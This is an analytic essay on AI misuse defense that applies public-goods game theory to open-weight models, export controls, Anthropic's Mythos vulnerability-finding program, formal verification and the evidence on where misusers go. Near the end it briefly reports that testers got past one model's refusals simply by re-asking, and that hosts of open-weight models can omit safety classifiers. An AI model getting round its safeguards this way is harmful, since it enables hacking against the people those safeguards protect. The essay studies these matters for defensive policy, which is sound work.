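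The weakest-link view also leads to a second policy, minimum standards for every provider, and some proposals would certify countries that enforce them. The arithmetic supports a high minimum much more than a modest one. Raising the one lax provider's chance of refusing from 10% to 90% raises the chance that all twenty refuse from 8% to 74%. But if the other nineteen also slip to 90%, perhaps because the law requires no more, the chance that all twenty refuse is only 12%.

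The United States appears to have left a gap in its own minimum safeguards. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, including Chinese models that many American companies use and models from American developers such as Meta. Reviewing these models after release would do little good. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after release, but only at the right chokepoints.

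### Falling costs and adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replied to Hendrycks and colleagues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees with them that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that the world can't yet reliably stop them. She objects that nonproliferation would fail and would greatly reduce people's freedom.

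Toner's argument depends on the difference between the best model at any given time and a fixed level of ability. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, so only a few companies can do it and governments can keep track of them. But the cost of matching last year's best model falls very quickly. Toner says a capability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Terrorists only need a model that can help a novice engineer smallpox or hack a power grid, even if better models exist.

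She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments could easily watch the large enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. The controls would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

A made-up example shows why stricter controls only delay this problem. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train at first, and the cost of matching it falls tenfold each year. A group with $1 million can then match it after three years. If chip controls raise the group's costs tenfold, it needs four years, and each further tenfold increase adds another year.

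The cost of using models has fallen quickly too. AISI reports that, on hacking tasks both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost $0.28. Toner's argument is mainly about the cost of training, but someone who downloads a finished model to misuse it pays only to run it.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what misusers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting the best models' abilities into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing drugs that work against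 many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

Delaying the spread of a capability can also lengthen the buffer. Toner supports limited efforts to do this, such as keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Another way is to recognize a dangerous capability earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people trying to make a bioweapon.

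### What a delay is worth

Hendrycks and colleagues come close to the same position at the end of their discussion, where they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" to malicious use but gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The remaining disagreement is about how much effort to put into gaining that time and how much into preparing defenses during it.

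Even a short delay could be very valuable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Monday AI Radar 21* (2026), estimated that releasing Mythos as an open-weight model in early 2026 would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's guess, but if the damage would have been $200 billion and a delay let defenders prevent a quarter of it, the delay would have been worth $50 billion. Nathan Lambert, who supports open-weight models and thinks people exaggerate their dangers, calls the 6 to 18 months before open developers reproduce a closed model's capability "a total blessing" in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026).

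Critics doubt that strict controls achieve much. R Street's *Model Panic* (2026) asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June 2026 warning from the cyber agencies of the United States and four close allies as an admission that they can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. The warning came less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that controls may draw money and political attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. If so, a government could lengthen the buffer and still end up less prepared.

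Toner concedes that her strategy may fail. A buffer may be too short, the necessary changes may be too hard to make, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. If several new threats arrive within a few years, she thinks the world's chances are poor. Her argument also covers only misuse. Chip controls may still limit who can build the largest computing clusters, and she is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

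The value of a delay depends on how quickly the people at risk can improve their defenses. AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. Browsers such as Chrome update often, so that may be long enough to fix many of their flaws. But a water plant may run old software whose developer has gone out of business, and a few months will help little unless somebody pays for a replacement.

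## The case that one strong defender can protect everyone

A water plant's old software may be beyond repair, but much of the software there and elsewhere is built from code that thousands of organizations share, and one defender can find and fix a flaw in that code for all of them. FFmpeg, a free program that many apps use to encode and decode video, had a flaw that went unnoticed for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, and FFmpeg's volunteer maintainers fixed it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

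Supporters of the best-shot view can point out that several of the most useful defenses are pieces of knowledge. Anyone can copy a repaired line of code, the formula for a vaccine or a method for spotting AI-run attacks at almost no cost, whereas a provider's refusal stops only requests to that provider. Protection then depends on how good the best version is, and one good search found what sixteen years of ordinary testing had missed. The view has limits even here, since each dose of a vaccine costs money to make and a software fix protects only those who install it.

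### Strong models for vetted defenders

The leading AI companies partly act on this view. When Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, it gave access to its Mythos Preview model to organizations including Apple, Microsoft and Google, a competitor. It also pledged up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it.

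In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

Since then, Anthropic has tried to share the model's results more widely than the model itself. It argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly, and that a user who receives only a patch or a security alert can do much less harm. Security products can therefore run Mythos 5 in the background, and business customers can have it scan code they own, with a person approving each patch. Security teams that want to use the model directly have to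 apply. Prices have also fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40.

OpenAI also has a security model, GPT-6 Cyber. On a hacking benchmark that Anthropic cites, Mythos 5.2 scored 76% and GPT-6 Cyber 61%, but each company used its own tasks, so the gap may mean little. Google runs OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source software for crashes. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

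Anthropic also publishes threat reports, such as its account of stolen API keys, that other defenders can use for free. Disclosing software flaws takes more care, because describing one before it is fixed also helps attackers. Outside security firms check the flaws Claude finds in open-source software, and the maintainers then hear about them privately and get time to issue a fix, according to the program's tracking page (Anthropic, 2026). For some early findings, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, so that it can later prove it had them at the time.

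### Proofs for 123 libraries

Even a very good search can miss some flaws, while a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of them. Writing such proofs, known as formal verification, has usually taken experts years per project. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, which specializes in this work, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) lists 15 authors, but Claude wrote the proofs.

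The team started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz, each of which feeds a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. These tests can't try every input, because a computer trying a million a second would need 38 billion years to get through the roughly 10²⁴ inputs that are ten bytes long. The team turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and a small, trusted program called the Rocq kernel checked every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

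The work took a few weeks and covered 239 tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), far too long for a person to read, so the automatic check is essential.

Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, mentions a flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's copy of the compression code zlib does what the published standard requires, which is a stronger result than the absence of crashes.

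Anyone whose software contains a repaired library benefits, without paying, once the repair reaches that software. That includes Anthropic's competitors and a clinic that has never heard of Theorem. The proofs did depend on tests that many other people had already written, though.

The repairs probably help more people than the proofs. The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V chips, which few office computers or servers use. Repairs to the source code carry over to other chips, but strictly speaking the proofs don't. The proofs also don't cover programs that do several things at once, code that a program loads while running, or hardware that misbehaves. Each new version of a library needs a new proof. Three weeks earlier, Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, had warned about AI-written proofs in general. They wrote in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that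 a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so a proof of the wrong statement is worth little. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but still doesn't feel confident on hearing that somebody has verified a system.

### Who pays for the best shot

The best-shot rule predicts that most people will free ride, as country B did in the earlier example. Blomquist and colleagues expect something similar in AI safety, because a company pays the full cost of its precautions but can't capture most of the benefit.

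In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from a shared good that it would pay the whole cost alone. Free riders don't stop such a group from getting the good. Anthropic may be such a member. It has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that underpin much of the internet and, in its words, "much of our own infrastructure". It also sells security products, and a reputation for finding flaws presumably helps to sell them.

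A privileged group can still end up with too little of the good. Suppose a flaw costs $10,000 to find and fix, and one large company would suffer 5% of the total harm if attackers used it.

| Harm to everyone if the flaw stays | Company's own share | Company pays the full $10,000 | A government pays half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2,500 | Flaw stays | Flaw stays |
| $150,000 | $7,500 | Flaw stays | Company fixes it |
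| $400,000 | $20,000 | Company fixes it | Company fixes it |

The company ignores every flaw that would do less than $200,000 of harm, including many that are well worth fixing for the world. Subsidizing the strongest defender makes more of these flaws worth its while to fix. Actual figures suggest that the world could gain a lot from such spending. Anthropic thinks cybercrime may cost about $500 billion a year, so its April pledges of $104 million would pay off for the world if they prevented about 1/4,800 of one year's losses. Anthropic would get back only a tiny share of that through its own improved security. The free usage in the pledges probably cost Anthropic less than its list price, which makes the pledges easier to explain.

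The strongest defender may also provide only the part of the defense that it does well. By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, but only 97 fixes had made it into the projects' own code. One excellent searcher can find the flaws, but checking and repairing them takes many hours from many people, so that work looks much more like summation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it the bottleneck. In August, the company set aside another $35 million in free usage to help open-source projects with this work, although volunteer maintainers may be shorter of time than of computing power.

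States can be privileged too. The United States would lose so much from a major attack that it might pay for defenses that protect everyone. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) propose that the country lead a coalition of capable allies to study what the worst people could do with the best models, and to build countermeasures. They argue that companies can't do this alone because some of the work needs classified information and other data that only governments have. Blomquist and colleagues warn that if great powers act separately, each may take the other's defensive work as a reason to race ahead.

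### When the strong defender fails or stops sharing

Relying on one defender makes its mistakes everyone's problem. If the mathematical description of a RISC-V chip contains an error, the error carries over to all 239 proofs. Theft is a worse danger, as the unauthorized access to Mythos through a vendor suggests. In May, Anthropic held a list of 21,119 possible flaws that no outsider had reviewed. If they were real as often as the reviewed ones, about 19,000 were genuine, and a thief who copied the list would have had many ways into other people's computers.

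Having several strong defenders reduces both dangers. If three laboratories each find 60% of the flaws in a program, and their successes are independent, together they find 94%, more than a single laboratory that finds 90%. If all three find the same 60%, the second and third serve only as backups in case the first fails. Publishing the work also helps. Anthropic is releasing some of the proofs and the components they rely on, and has invited others to check them.

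The strong defender may also withhold help from some countries. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 even from the organizations it had vetted. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access for "a set of US organizations". By then, Project Glasswing had expanded to more than fifteen countries, and a foreign power company that had planned its security work around the model could do nothing about the US decision.

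Defenders of the best-shot view can reply that a government can cut off access to a model but can't take back a fix. Once the libexpat repair is public, it protects a bank in Shanghai as well as one in Chicago. This reply works well for open-source software but less well for programs that are popular only in a rival country, since the strong defender may never look at them. A government could also keep a flaw secret so that its own spies can use it. The coalition that Zelikow and colleagues want is deliberately selective, and Anthropic says that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Countries outside these groups have good reason to pay for a second-best defender of their own, even if that money is wasted under the pure best-shot rule.

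Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Such a body would limit one company's power to choose whom to help. It would do little to overcome export controls unless the government that imposed them exempted it.

### When attackers have the same skill

A model that finds flaws for a software company can also find them for a thief. Zelikow and colleagues compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle dangerous pathogens and sometimes create them, so they work in expensive high-security laboratories. The comparison supports Anthropic's practice of giving most customers patches and keeping the model to itself. It no longer holds when other companies build equally capable models or publish them for anyone to download.

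Anthropic's security researchers answer with the history of fuzzing, the kind of testing that OSS-Fuzz does. When large-scale fuzzing began, people feared that it would help attackers find flaws faster. It did, but it is now a standard part of defense. Anthropic expects language models to become one too, but concedes that attackers may gain more in the short term. This is one precedent, chosen by a company that sells such models, and it doesn't show how long any advantage for attackers would last.

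A better argument for defenders applies at least to new software, which its developer can scan before anyone else sees it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each scan has an independent 80% chance of finding any one of them. Three scans before release leave 0.8 flaws on average, so an attacker who scans once with the same model will usually find nothing. If the model instead misses the same 20 flaws every time, three scans leave all 20, but an attacker using the same model will miss them too. Either way, the developer is fairly safe until someone has a better model, and then it matters a great deal whether developers or attackers get to use it first.

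Software already in use has no such private period. Attackers can scan open-source code as soon as they have a capable model, so its defenders need the model earlier. With Mythos, they had only nine weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 has safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure, so how much of the defenders' advantage remains depends on how well those safeguards work.

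## The case that defenses are mixed and push attackers elsewhere

Anthropic's work seems to follow two rules. The flaws its models find can lead to fixes for everyone, which fits the best-shot rule. But the safeguards on Fable 5 protect people only until another provider offers an equally capable model without them, which fits the weakest-link rule. Misuse defense may therefore be several goods, each with its own rule.

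### Three kinds of AI safety

Blomquist and colleagues take this view of AI safety in general, including accidents as well as misuse. They treat shared standards for assessing AI systems as an aggregate effort, their term for summation. They compare these standards to the rules on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, because those rules needed cooperation from both the countries that made the gases and those that used them. They treat basic safety and monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, much as a disease that arises in one place can spread across borders. Their best-shot examples are breakthroughs in formal verification and in robustness, which means making systems behave reliably under unusual or hostile conditions.

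Blomquist and colleagues give each kind one cautious paragraph, without a model or a test, and some of the reasoning is shaky. Under aggregate effort, they discuss "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move to places with lighter rules. But if developers can move that easily, the laxest country's rules matter most, which is the weakest-link rule. The comparison with disease also leaves out that a misuser, unlike a virus, may choose the country with the poorest monitoring.

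Their practical advice is sounder. Negotiating an international agreement wastes time when each company can take the measure alone, and so does working on companies one by one when the measure needs countries to coordinate.

### Seven defenses

Specific defenses are easier to classify than whole fields. The reasons below are based on how each defense works, because there is little data on how separate efforts combine. Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order. Screening means checking who is buying the DNA and whether it matches a dangerous pathogen.

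| Defense | Closest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Best-shot | Once one defender finds and reports it, a second discovery adds nothing |
| Installing its fix | None; mostly private | Each installation protects one machine and whatever depends on it |
| Model refusals | Weakest-link, among equally capable models | A misuser can take a refused request to the laxest provider |
| Screening gene-synthesis orders | Weakest-link | A buyer whom one company turns away can try a company that doesn't check |
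| Police cooperation | Weakest-link for offenders who can move, summation for the rest | Mobile gangs can settle where the police ignore them, but arresting a gang that stays put removes one threat |
| Sharing threat reports | Summation | Defenders see different attacks, so most reports add something |
| Medical countermeasures | Best-shot for discovery, summation for doses | One laboratory's vaccine can serve the world, but somebody must make and deliver each dose |

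Several of these defenses work only in combination. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of finding a flaw before attackers do, and 60% of users install the fix in time. The average user's chance of protection is then 54%. Making defenders certain to find the flaw first would raise it to 60%, while getting 90% of users to install the fix would raise it to 81%. A donor who classified software security as a best-shot good would fund the search, which is the less effective improvement in this example.

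Sometimes the best defender to spend on is the one most connected to others, rather than the weakest or the strongest. As the Lockerbie bombing showed, an airline's safety depends partly on how other airlines screen the bags they pass on, which gives each one less reason to be careful. *Games and Terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira, 2008) describes a proposal by the economists Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther to help the airlines with the most connecting flights first, since improving their security does the most for the whole system. For AI misuse, the equivalent might be helping a software supplier with thousands of customers, even if its security is already average.

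### When guarding one target endangers another

Installing a fix fits none of the three rules, and it points to a more serious objection. If a defense only sends attackers to another target, it is not a public good. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) adds to the economists' usual rules a "weakest-target" game, in which attackers hit only whoever is least protected.

Suppose three shops have security levels of 2, 5 and 9. Attackers hit the shop at level 2. If that shop raises its level to 6, they hit the shop at level 5 instead, so the extra security only changes which shop they hit.

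Terrorism provides the standard example. Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) shows that over the next three years, skyjackings fell steeply while kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose. The shift probably increased deaths, since kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than skyjackings did. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on embassy grounds fell and attacks on diplomats elsewhere rose.

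The two trends after 1973 don't prove that the same people switched. Some hijackers only wanted to get to Cuba, and a kidnapping would not have taken them there, so the detectors may have prevented their crimes without causing others.

How far attackers move also depends on whether they can see which targets are defended. Visible defenses can endanger undefended neighbors by sending more attacks their way, though hidden defenses can protect them. At the costs and success rate of the hacker who attacked 1,200 shops, $5,000 buys 1,250 attempts and about 104 break-ins. Suppose half of all shops became impossible to break into. If the hacker could tell which ones, all 1,250 attempts would go to the other half, and there would still be about 104 break-ins. If the hacker couldn't tell, half the attempts would be hopeless and the number would fall to about 52.

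A single government that guards many sites should sometimes advertise its defenses. In models that Sandler and Siqueira review, the government gains by showing attackers which sites are well defended, so that they choose less valuable ones, and it leaves some sites unguarded because an attack there would do little damage. These results count against the idea that every weak link needs strengthening. However, the models assume that one government bears all the losses. When countries defend themselves separately, attacks that one country diverts may hit targets in another, such as hospitals.

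The same models also compare guarding individual sites with guarding the border, which makes every site inside safer. An AI provider's safeguards are more like border defenses, because they protect all potential victims of its model's misuse at once. Misusers can still switch to another AI model, but blocking their requests doesn't push the attack from one victim to another.

### Guarding at home and acting at the source

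Governments can also act against attackers, for example by arresting a gang or seizing its servers. This reduces the danger for every country the gang might attack, so each country would rather another did it. Arce and Sandler (2005) argue in *Counterterrorism* that governments therefore do too little against attackers and often spend too much on guarding themselves.

A small game shows why. Two countries, A and B, face the same gang. Acting at the source costs a country 6 and is worth 4 to each of the two, figures that Sandler and Arce (2003) use in *Terrorism & game theory*. Suppose also that guarding costs a country 3 and is worth 5 to it, but costs the other country 4 by diverting attacks there. A's net gain is then:

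| A's choice | B acts at the source | B does nothing | B guards itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at the source | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| Does nothing | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Guards itself | 6 | 2 | −2 |

Guarding is the best choice for A and for B whatever the other does, so both guard and each ends up at −2. This is the worst combined result of the nine possible, although acting together would have given each country 2. According to Sandler and Siqueira, the outcome is the same if countries may also choose to both guard and act.

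The outcome changes if the gang has a favorite target. Suppose A suffers most of the attacks, so that acting at the source is worth 10 to A instead of 4. A then does better by acting than by guarding, whatever B does, and B guards itself while benefiting from A's action. Arce and Sandler note that terrorists can, ironically, solve a coordination problem for governments by concentrating on one of them. The Zhuhai hacker may be a similar case, since the Chinese police had their own reason to make an arrest that would also have protected the Malaysian victims.

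In *Global Terrorism*, Sandler and Siqueira (2006) found that countries guard themselves too much when an attack harms only the country where it happens. They guard too little when attacks also hurt foreigners and foreign interests, because each country ignores the safety its defenses give to others. A local shop fits the first case, and a software supplier with customers in thirty countries fits the second. In both cases, countries do too little to stop attacks at the source.

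Having one country lead doesn't solve the problem either. A country that acts first against the attackers does less than before, because it expects the others to make up part of the difference. They do, but total effort still falls. With guarding, a first mover can reduce waste, because it knows that others will respond to its extra spending by guarding more too.

This affects the table's entry on threat reports. Sandler and Arce warn that sharing intelligence about attackers' preferences can make matters worse if governments don't also coordinate their defenses, because each government uses the information to push attacks abroad. The danger seems greatest for reports about attackers' intended targets. A report on how an attack works is more likely to add to everyone's protection, because software companies can use it to block the method everywhere.

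Acting at the source can also provoke retaliation. After American planes bombed Libya in April 1986, terrorist attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months and took about a year to return to their earlier average, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler. Thieves are less likely than terrorists to seek revenge for an arrest, but politically motivated hackers might.

### Closing havens one at a time

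Offenders can also move between host countries, and a country may earn money by sheltering them. The closest worked-out theory is about tax havens. Elsayyad and Konrad (2012) argue in *Fighting multiple tax havens* that closing havens one by one makes the remaining ones more profitable and therefore harder to close.

Their model has one large country and two havens. Some of the country's capital never leaves. Some would go only to one particular haven, perhaps because of its language or location, and the rest goes wherever costs are lowest. The country first decides whether to pay the havens to close. It then sets its tax rate, and any haven still open sets its fee.

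Suppose residents own $100 billion of capital and the highest possible tax is 30%. Of this capital, $70 billion stays at home, $10 billion would go only to haven 1 and $5 billion only to haven 2. The remaining $15 billion goes to the cheaper haven. The formulas in Elsayyad and Konrad's working-paper version then give these earnings:

| Havens open | Haven 1 earns | Haven 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $3.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
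| Only haven 1 | $7.5 billion | – |
| Only haven 2 | – | $6.0 billion |

When both havens are open, they undercut each other to win the $15 billion. If only one is open, it can charge as much as the tax it helps people avoid. If the country offers to pay both havens to close, on condition that both accept, neither can hope to be the last one open, so $5.4 billion is enough. If the country instead closes haven 1 first, for $3.0 billion, haven 2 then demands $6.0 billion, for a total of $9.0 billion. Starting with haven 2 costs $9.9 billion in total.

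Whether the country should pay depends on how much it values tax revenue. If a dollar of revenue is worth $1.50 to it, because other taxes do economic damage, closing both havens is worth at most $6.6 billion, so the joint offer succeeds and the sequential one fails. Elsayyad and Konrad prove that the sequential offer always fails in their model, however much the country values revenue. The difference in cost is largest when no capital is loyal to either haven. Competition then drives fees to zero, so the joint offer costs nothing, while closing the havens one after the other costs the full tax on all the mobile capital.

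If a joint deal is impossible, the country should start with the strongest haven, but most of the agreements rich countries had signed by 2010 were with smaller havens.

The tax-haven theory applies only partly to cybercrime. If gangs pay officials for protection, closing one haven lets officials in the next one charge more, which gives them more reason to keep the gangs. But in the tax model, the large country's own residents pay the higher fees, so closing a single haven leaves the country worse off than closing none. In cybercrime, the criminals pay, and higher fees make crime less profitable, so closing some havens may still help. Many host governments also earn nothing from offenders and just lack trained police.

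The theory applies even less to AI providers. Misusers probably bring in little revenue, and a company that publishes a model for free earns nothing when they download it. Such a company doesn't profit more from misusers as others tighten their safeguards, although it may have other reasons not to tighten its own.

### Where the three positions part

The weakest-link view and the displacement objection both depend on offenders moving. A lax provider or host country sets everyone's risk only if misusers go there, and guarding a shop endangers its neighbor only if attackers turn to the neighbor instead. Evidence that most offenders stay put would therefore weaken both. Displacement can also be partial. If guarding some targets stops 100 attacks and causes 60 elsewhere, it still prevents 40 overall. Studies of cybercrime after police action can help measure the share of attacks that move.

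The second dispute is about how to get a weak country to improve its protection. In the earlier example, country B valued protection at only 2 and stopped at 50%. Paying half of B's costs would raise its protection to 75%, as would a sanction that costs B 2 whenever the defense fails. B would welcome the aid, which leaves it 0.5 better off, and resist the sanction, which leaves it 0.7 worse off. We can't tell from theory which works better in practice, because that depends on why the country is weak. Sanctions can motivate a government that doesn't care, but one that lacks skilled staff may need help.

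Both methods have side effects. International monitoring lists can hurt a whole economy. Lagarda and Verastegui Lira (2026) estimate in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* that one such list cuts a listed country's inflows of money by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that accepting foreign aid against terrorists can cause a public outcry that destabilizes the host government. Blomquist and colleagues add that developing countries may see AI safety requirements as a barrier to their growth, which could make either method look like an attempt to hold them back.

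The best-shot view depends most on whether fixes spread in time. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is, so they race to exploit it while defenders install the fix. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines get the fix each week. If attackers need two weeks to build a working attack, a quarter of the machines are still exposed when it is ready. If AI lets them build it in a day, about 91% are still exposed.

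## Whether misusers turn to the least guarded AI models

Companies with strong safeguards still catch many misusers, so not all of them go straight to the laxest provider. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. About two-thirds of the users had built malware or other attack tools with AI, according to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

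Taken strictly, the weakest-link rule is therefore wrong about AI providers. It could still be nearly right if those 832 were stragglers and most misusers had already moved to laxer models, where Anthropic can't see them. To judge that, we need to know how investigators found their cases and what they could have missed.

### What the companies can see

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Its September 2026 report on misuse describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from hacking and fraud to surveillance, biology and weapons. Some investigations began when a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, blocked a request. Others began with a search for weapons work or an outside tip. Anthropic chose notable or new cases and warns that they aren't typical, so they show what people try to do with Claude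 but not how many try it. Anthropic also can't see what users do after they leave Claude. It can see someone write propaganda, but it needs public reporting and other companies' data to learn whether anyone read it.

Google has a wider view because its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on those investigations, Google's own research and what people did with its model Gemini. In one case, criminals were planning a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw that would have let them skip the second login step of a popular administration tool. Google told the developer and may have prevented the attack. The criminals' program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so Google is highly confident that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw. Google doesn't think the model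 was Gemini but doesn't name another, so we can't tell whether the criminals chose a weakly guarded one.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia. The network used ChatGPT to commit investment fraud, fake romances and impersonate the police, according to George Balston's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. OpenAI can see what such a network does in ChatGPT, but not what its members do with other developers' models.

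Balston writes that most documented misuse so far has involved closed models, whose developers don't release the model files. We would expect that even if most misuse involved open-weight models. Suppose 1,000 people misuse AI, 800 of them with open-weight models and 200 with closed ones. The companies catch 30% of the 200, or 60 people. Nobody monitors the other 800, and investigators happen to find 2% of them, or 16. Closed models then account for 79% of the documented cases but 20% of the misuse. These numbers are invented, and most misuse may in fact involve closed models, but we can't tell from the published cases alone.

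### Evidence that starts from an attack

Evidence from investigating break-ins depends less on which AI companies were watching for misuse. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, published such evidence on November 24, 2026. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, three of its staff wrote that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. They blamed the wide availability of programs that run hacking agents, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to a company's model without the company's permission (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

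The agency relied on organizations that had reported incidents. The hacking programs cause a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so defenders can detect them easily, and the NCSC named six. One is Cairn, which the hacker who attacked 1,200 shops used. Another, Artex, reportedly played a part in a break-in at the European Commission in October. A victim has much more trouble identifying the model, because it usually runs on somebody else's computer and the victim sees only the commands that reach its own network.

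The NCSC's remark about models and resellers partly supports both sides. On the weakest-link view, a misuser would pick a cheap open-weight model. But illegal resellers mostly deal in closed models with safeguards, such as Claude, and would have few customers if the lax models were just as good and just as easy to get. Martin gives no figures for how many attackers chose each route. The NCSC had forecast a similar mixture in 2025, expecting only the most capable states to get the full benefit of AI for hacking and most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

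Evidence from attackers' machines and habits also suggests that they use a mixture of AI tools. The hackers behind the shop and Zhuhai campaigns apparently tried both DeepSeek and Western tools, and the FortiGate attackers used at least two commercial services. These are only three cases, and the attackers whom investigators can trace may well be the careless ones.

Criminal markets are a poor guide to which AI models misusers choose. Google Threat Intelligence Group has previously described AI tools for sale there, but says that both state-backed hackers and criminals keep turning to ordinary commercial models. Some sellers also lie about which model they provide. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, while stealing their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. Anyone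 going by advertisements or positive reviews would have counted those customers as Claude users.

### How much laxer the lax models are

Good comparisons of safeguards are scarce. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The closest evidence for Claude comes from one Iranian user who was building malware to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, though Anthropic says its safeguards did less well on the user's other requests. These results come from different tasks, and one involves a single person, so they suggest a big difference between the models but don't measure it.

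Company policies differ a lot too. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found in 2024 that some developers had strong safety procedures while others had no structured framework. Three of its researchers add in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing any assessment of them against its own safety framework.

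An open-weight model's safeguards also depend on the many firms that host it and sell access to it. The refusals that the developer trained into the model come with its files, but a classifier is separate software that a host can leave out. RUSI's Balston reviewed the published documents of five prominent hosts. None described a classifier that checks every request and every answer. Where a host offered one, customers, including misusers, could generally choose whether and how to use it. A host may do more checking than it documents.

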